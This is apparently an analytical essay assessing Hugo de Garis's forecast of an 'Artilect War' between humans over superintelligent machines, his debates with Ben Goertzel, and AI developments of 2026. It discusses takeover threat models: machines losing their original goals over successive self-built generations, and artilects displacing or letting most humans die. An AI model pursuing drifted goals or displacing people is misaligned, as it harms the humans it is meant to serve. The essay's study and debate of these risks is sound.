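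The argument about cosmic rays is easier to answer. De Garis feared that a ray could strike a molecule-sized circuit inside a friendly artilect and alter its goals. Engineers already protect computers from stray errors by storing information redundantly. If a machine keeps three copies of every bit and uses the majority value, that value is wrong only when at least two copies flip. If each copy has a probability *p* of flipping before the next check, the probability of this is about 3*p*². When *p* is one in a million, that is three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so engineers would need to store them apart.

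De Garis had suggested a remedy himself in the 2008 paper, where he expected artilects to be topological quantum computers. He described such computers as "robust against noise".

### The politicians' veto

De Garis's remaining argument is political. He expected Terran politicians to outlaw artilects whatever the institute told them, because the stakes were too high, and concluded that there was no point in funding the institute. 33rd Square considered this by far his weakest argument, because somebody somewhere would go ahead despite a ban. It compared the argument to saying that nobody will ever clone a human because the law forbids it.

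Goertzel and Pitt had made a fuller case against bans that February. They imagine an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and governments that useful human-level AI is within reach. They argue that afterward, countries that stayed out of a ban would pull ahead while the others negotiated, and secret AI research would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A ban that failed might leave the work to "rogue nations" with less interest in safety.

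Before the Sputnik moment, governments would struggle to define what they were banning. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on tests for progress towards AGI. Goertzel and Pitt ask exactly how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government outlawed it.

Their point about detection is weaker now that the largest models need huge data centres. But de Garis's argument fails whether or not bans work. If a ban holds, nobody builds artilects and the Terrans have no reason to go to war. If it fails, as his scenario requires, somebody builds them, and it matters a great deal whether anyone has learned to make them friendly.

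His argument is stronger if he claims only that safety research won't satisfy the Terrans. Goertzel and Pitt hope for systems that are "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly. Even if researchers did much better than that and put the chance at 90%, a Terran could still fear a one-in-ten chance of extermination. That is forty times the 0.25% at which, on the earlier assumptions, a first strike killing ten million people would start to save lives on average. The objection to starting a gigadeath war still applies, but a partly successful safety programme might not calm anyone who thought a quick strike would work.

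### De Garis in the AI risk literature

De Garis's first essay on the political problem came twelve years before *Creating Friendly AI* and already treated a conflict between humans as a central danger. The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, concentrated on the machine itself. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* covers friendly AI and what motives to expect from a superintelligence. *Why We Need Friendly AI* describes giving an AI human values as a challenging problem that "may be possible" to solve, with enormous benefits if someone does.

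Researchers knew of de Garis, but there is little sign that he changed what they worked on. Goertzel and Pitt cite him on the motives of superhuman minds, not on the war. Sotala and Yampolskiy list 18 works for the view that AGI could be a catastrophic or existential risk, and his book seems to be one of them. They argue that people may gradually hand power to machines through automation, or that machines may suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. Neither danger depends on a war between humans over whether to build the machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy count merging with machines among the more promising responses for the medium term, while de Garis thought it would bring the Terrans' first strike closer.

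The war itself appears in more popular writing. In the *Berkeley Scientific Journal* article *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of the Human Race*, Pavlacka (2012) mentions it as a possible result of public fear of AGI. In *Countdown to Gigadeath*, the newsletter writer joebot calls de Garis's future the "most gruesome" and the most honest of those that transhumanists project.

joebot suggests that de Garis may matter most for his influence on Chinese technology culture. The evidence is that he worked in Wuhan and Xiamen, and that some Chinese researchers now sound like Cosmists. Huang Tiejun, dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told a conference: "Our human race is only at one stage. Why stop?" De Garis would probably agree, but nothing in the remark connects it to him. Moravec had already described supremely intelligent machines as the next stage of evolution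 in 1988, the year before de Garis wrote his first essay on artilects.

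## The later recordings and the debates with Ben Goertzel

Ford kept recording de Garis after 2014, and their conversations turned towards what people should do about visibly improving machines. In his description of one video, *AI, Species Dominance and Our Cybernetic Future*, Ford writes that AI will become a central political issue once it is clearly approaching human level, and that nations will compete in a dangerous arms race. De Garis advises people who want to stay relevant to merge with the machines.

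This advice is odd coming from him, because in 2012 he mocked the transhumanists for looking forward to an augmented humanity, and in his 2008 paper the Cyborgs help bring on the war. He may have meant it for individuals who want to keep a job, not as a way to prevent a war. But his own scenario implies that if millions of people followed it, the Terrans would become more frightened.

Ford doesn't date the recording, but 2015 or later is a reasonable guess. His description asks for donations in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network opened in July 2015, so he probably wrote it after that. He could still have filmed earlier, or added the request to an older description.

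Lifeboat Foundation's *Musing on Understanding & AI* describes the other video, a conversation of more than 75 minutes in the Dandenong Ranges, the hills east of Melbourne. It began as an interview with de Garis and became a discussion with Ford and Michel de Haan, both off camera. This video is easier to date because near the end they recommend the documentary about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The film came out in 2017, according to KidSpirit's *AlphaGo*, so the conversation took place that year or later.

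It may well date from around 2020. Ford organizes Future Day, an annual event about the future, and in 2020 he devoted the Melbourne event to whether machines can understand anything or only predict. His Meetup announcement lists a talk by de Garis on "AGI, understanding and the Artilect War" and an online talk by Goertzel. Lifeboat Foundation noted that audio of de Garis's talk and of a panel went online afterwards. But the match in subject doesn't settle the date, because Ford was still discussing the subject two years later. Lifeboat Foundation's *How Superintelligent AI Will Likely Transform Our Future* (2022) announces a talk in which he discusses how AI might come to understand things.

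Understanding matters to de Garis's prediction because his computing estimate measures only speed. The three men ask whether AlphaGo understands Go, and whether a slight rule change after training would confuse it. A person who understood the game would adapt. They also discuss two routes to strong AI, engineering it and copying the brain. De Garis's forecast of a long warning period assumed that strong AI would come from slowly copying the brain, but AlphaGo was a success for the engineering route, though a narrow one.

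### The 2025 debate and the earlier dates

Ford brought de Garis and Goertzel together for Future Day in 2025 to discuss AGI and the singularity. De Garis now expected AGI within a decade, and Goertzel thought it might take only three years. De Garis still doubted that anyone could achieve alignment, the current term for making an AI's goals match what people want.

Goertzel's forecast for AGI has hardly changed in twenty years. He told Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he had agreed with Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 when Kurzweil published it in 2005, and he was still giving that date in 2026. De Garis has changed his forecast much more. Around 2001 he told Goertzel that real AI was many decades off. By 2026 he was treating current AI systems almost as intellectual companions, according to *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), the Lifeboat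 Foundation's summary of an interview apparently conducted by Roman Yampolskiy.

This is a serious problem for a forecast of war in the second half of the century. The Terrans have to fight before artilects exist, or at the latest while they are emerging. If AGI arrives by 2035, a war after 2050 requires AGI to exist for at least 15 years without leading to an artilect. Goertzel expects the step from AGI to artilect to take months, since a machine as capable as its designers could improve its own code and hardware.

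De Garis could defend his date by pointing out that an AGI is only about as capable as a person, and that a godlike machine may need hardware nobody knows how to build. But then people would live alongside AGI for decades before the war and learn a good deal about how it behaves, which would make it harder to explain why they went to war over fear of the unknown.

The alternative is an earlier war. De Garis had conceded that the war would not happen if the "climbing time" before the machines' explosive growth lasted less than about five years. If the climbing time began with the chatbots of late 2022, it would last about seven years by Goertzel's date and about twelve by de Garis's. That is just about enough by de Garis's own standard, but four of those years have already passed, and the two sides would have to organise and arm for a world war in the years that remain.

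By de Garis's method, an earlier war would also kill fewer people. Extending his graph of war deaths to 2035 gives roughly 0.75 to 2.4 billion, compared with 4 to 17 billion for 2090. The graph was never good evidence, but even if one accepts it, a war in 2035 would not clearly reach gigadeath.

### Whether early benefits would calm the Terrans

Goertzel suggested in 2025 that the early benefits of AGI could reduce opposition to it. If AGI cured common diseases before the Cosmist and Terran camps formed, many potential Terrans might never join. A politician proposing a ban would have to tell patients that their treatment would stop.

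The benefits would also raise the threshold for a first strike. For a strike that kills ten million people, the threshold was a 0.25% risk of extermination. If AGI would save six million lives a year, about a tenth of all deaths, for 20 years, a successful strike would prevent it from saving 120 million people. With an even chance of success, the strike would therefore cause another 60 million deaths on average, and the threshold would rise to 1.75%.

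That is a sevenfold increase, but it wouldn't change the mind of a Terran who put the risk at one in ten. So the benefits would mainly persuade undecided people. The benefits might even make the most committed Terrans more dangerous, because a popular technology is hard to ban and those Terrans might conclude that force was their only option.

Goertzel also told Shapira that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humans from annihilating themselves through stupidity and bad social organisation. A Terran who accepted this could no longer treat a world without artilects as the safe option. But Goertzel said that AI less intelligent than humans could kill everybody, for example if buggy code gained control of nuclear and biological weapons. In de Garis's 2001 draft, accidents of this kind turn the public against the machines.

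De Garis had allowed for benefits from the start. In his scenario, people become afraid even though household robots are popular. The evidence so far is closer to his view than to Goertzel's. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots in autumn 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's poll found little enthusiasm for a rush to superhuman AI. But a medical breakthrough, such as a cure for cancer, might change more minds than chatbots have.

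### The successor argument

The two men met again for Future Day 2026, with Ford as moderator. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* reproduces the video's description, which includes the questions of whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. De Garis first spoke alone for more than 20 minutes, and Goertzel replied for 14. Judging by the chapter headings, they then spent more time discussing how superintelligent machines would treat people than why people would fight each other.

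They had little reason to argue about how intelligent the machines could become. Goertzel told Shapira that it was "kind of absurd" to debate whether humans are near the maximum possible intelligence. He said evolution made the cheetah fast, but nobody thinks physics rules out a faster runner. He also recalled de Garis's claim that a grain of sand could hold a quadrillion times the intelligence of all humanity if computers worked at scales far smaller than an atom. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and the figure is millions of times higher than the one de Garis gave for a grain in 2012.

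De Garis and Goertzel disagree about whether good intentions can survive that much growth. De Garis had long doubted that a machine would stay friendly as it changed itself. The debate made this doubt clearer by pointing out that aligning the first generation of machines doesn't ensure that later generations will be aligned. The first AGI designs a better one, which then designs a better one still, and people may be able to inspect only the first few.

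Some assumed numbers show why this is worrying. Suppose that each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, and that each handover is independent of the others. The chance that the original goals survive 100 generations is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

With 99.9% fidelity per generation, the chance that the original goals survive is about 90% after 100 generations but only 37% after 1,000. Any fixed rate of failure, however small, eventually destroys them.

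The reply, which extends Yudkowsky's argument about self-modification, is that the generations are not independent. A machine that wants to help people has a reason to make sure its successor does too, and it can test the successor, compare it with the original design and refuse to switch it on. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than humans at preserving its goals. If so, the failure rate should fall as the machines improve.

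This makes an enormous difference to the result. Suppose that the first handover has a 1% chance of failing and that the chance halves each time. The total chance of failure is then less than

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%,

however many generations follow.

So the dispute depends on whether the machines get better at checking their successors faster than the successors get harder to check. De Garis can answer that each generation is in the same position relative to the next as humans are to the first artilect, in which case the failure rate might rise. A cautious machine could decline to build anything it couldn't check. But if several machines were competing, the least cautious would move ahead, and it would also be the most likely to lose its original goals.

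Goertzel told Shapira that one argument worth having is whether an AGI with human-like values would keep them or drift to something utterly different.

Ford worries that goal preservation could lock in bad goals as well as good ones. The better goal preservation works as a reply to de Garis, the more this matters. People would presumably want a machine that keeps its concern for them but remains willing to correct its ideas about what that concern requires. This is harder to specify than either fixed goals or freely changing ones, because the machine has to distinguish the goals that are open to correction from those that are not.

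### Butterflies and compassion

Another hope, which doesn't depend on controlling the machines, is that artilects might value humans as humans value butterflies, as harmless and beautiful creatures worth having around. There is a hint of this in the description of the 2026 debate, which includes a question about a future universe that still finds people "aesthetically pleasing".

Butterflies are an unfortunate example, because their numbers in the United States fell by 22% between 2000 and 2020, as Edwards and colleagues (2025) found in *Rapid butterfly declines across the United States during the 21st century*. Hardly anyone dislikes butterflies, but people wanted the land for something else or sprayed it with insecticide to protect crops. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* makes the general point that humans dominate other species, and have driven some extinct, mainly because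 of their superior cognitive abilities. By analogy, an artilect could admire people and still take what they need to live.

This kind of admiration is also more for the species than for the individual. Someone who loves butterflies may be content with a few healthy populations in nature reserves. An artilect with the same attitude could preserve a million humans and let the other billions die.

The hope would be more reasonable if artilects didn't want the Earth. In the Dandenong Ranges, de Garis, Ford and de Haan discussed the transcension hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilisations shrink into smaller and denser forms instead of spreading through space. This would help explain why nobody has seen aliens, and artilects that shrank this way might leave people alone. But they also discussed the obvious objection that there seems to be no reason for all of them to shrink. If one in a thousand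 preferred to expand, it could end up with most of the territory.

Goertzel proposes building compassion into the first AGI. This is a better aim than the butterfly hope, because a compassionate machine would care what happened to each person whether or not it found people attractive. It also gives engineers something to work on, whereas the butterfly hope depends entirely on the artilect's taste.

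He has two arguments that the compassion would last, and they don't fit together very well. The first is that a superintelligence may converge on compassionate values even if it starts out "kind of nasty", in which case the values of the first AGI hardly matter in the long run. He admitted to Shapira that he had tried to convince himself of this convergence and had not quite managed it. The second is that early values persist, in which case the first AGI matters a great deal, but so does everything that could go wrong between generations.

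Relying on the first AGI raises another problem. Goertzel wants development to be open and decentralised so that no company or government controls it, but this makes it easier for somebody else to build a less compassionate machine soon afterwards. A jump from AGI to superintelligence within months might give the first machine a decisive lead, but it would also leave people very little time to find out whether its compassion was real.

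In de Garis's terms Goertzel is a Cosmist, since he wants to build artilects. Goertzel also uses "Cosmism" for his own philosophy, which he set out in *The Cosmist Manifesto*, a 2010 book that London Futurists' *The case for open decentralized beneficial general intelligence, with Ben Goertzel* lists among his works. His Cosmism values joy, growth and choice, and draws on an older Russian movement of the same name. Someone could accept all of it without agreeing with de Garis that one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings.

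### The forecast and the events of 2026

De Garis was right about the rivalry between the United States and China. In early November 2026 President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails on AI, provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. De Garis gave much the same reason for thinking governments wouldn't stop. But he expected the competition to centre on robot soldiers, whereas the leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models from private companies.

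Alarm has also spread among the people who build AI, but they haven't behaved as de Garis predicted. He expected worried weapons researchers to resign and leave the work to Cosmists. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for control over the speed, which is far short of the Terran demand that nobody build artilects. In de Garis's scenario, the heads of the industry are mostly Cosmists out of self-interest, but some of them agreed with their employees. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

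The closest match to his species dominance debate came in November. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and Axios stood by its report. De Garis had expected powerful people to defend the Cosmist side openly, but the industry's leaders all wanted to be seen as supporting human control. The argument was about who makes decisions, and nobody in it claimed that building superintelligent AI would justify human extinction.

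In April 2026 police in San Francisco arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the danger of human extinction from AI. De Garis had predicted in 2008 that people would attack the heads of AI companies and burn down their factories, so this is close to an early step in his scenario. But his scenario also includes rival political parties and armed camps, which did not exist in 2026.
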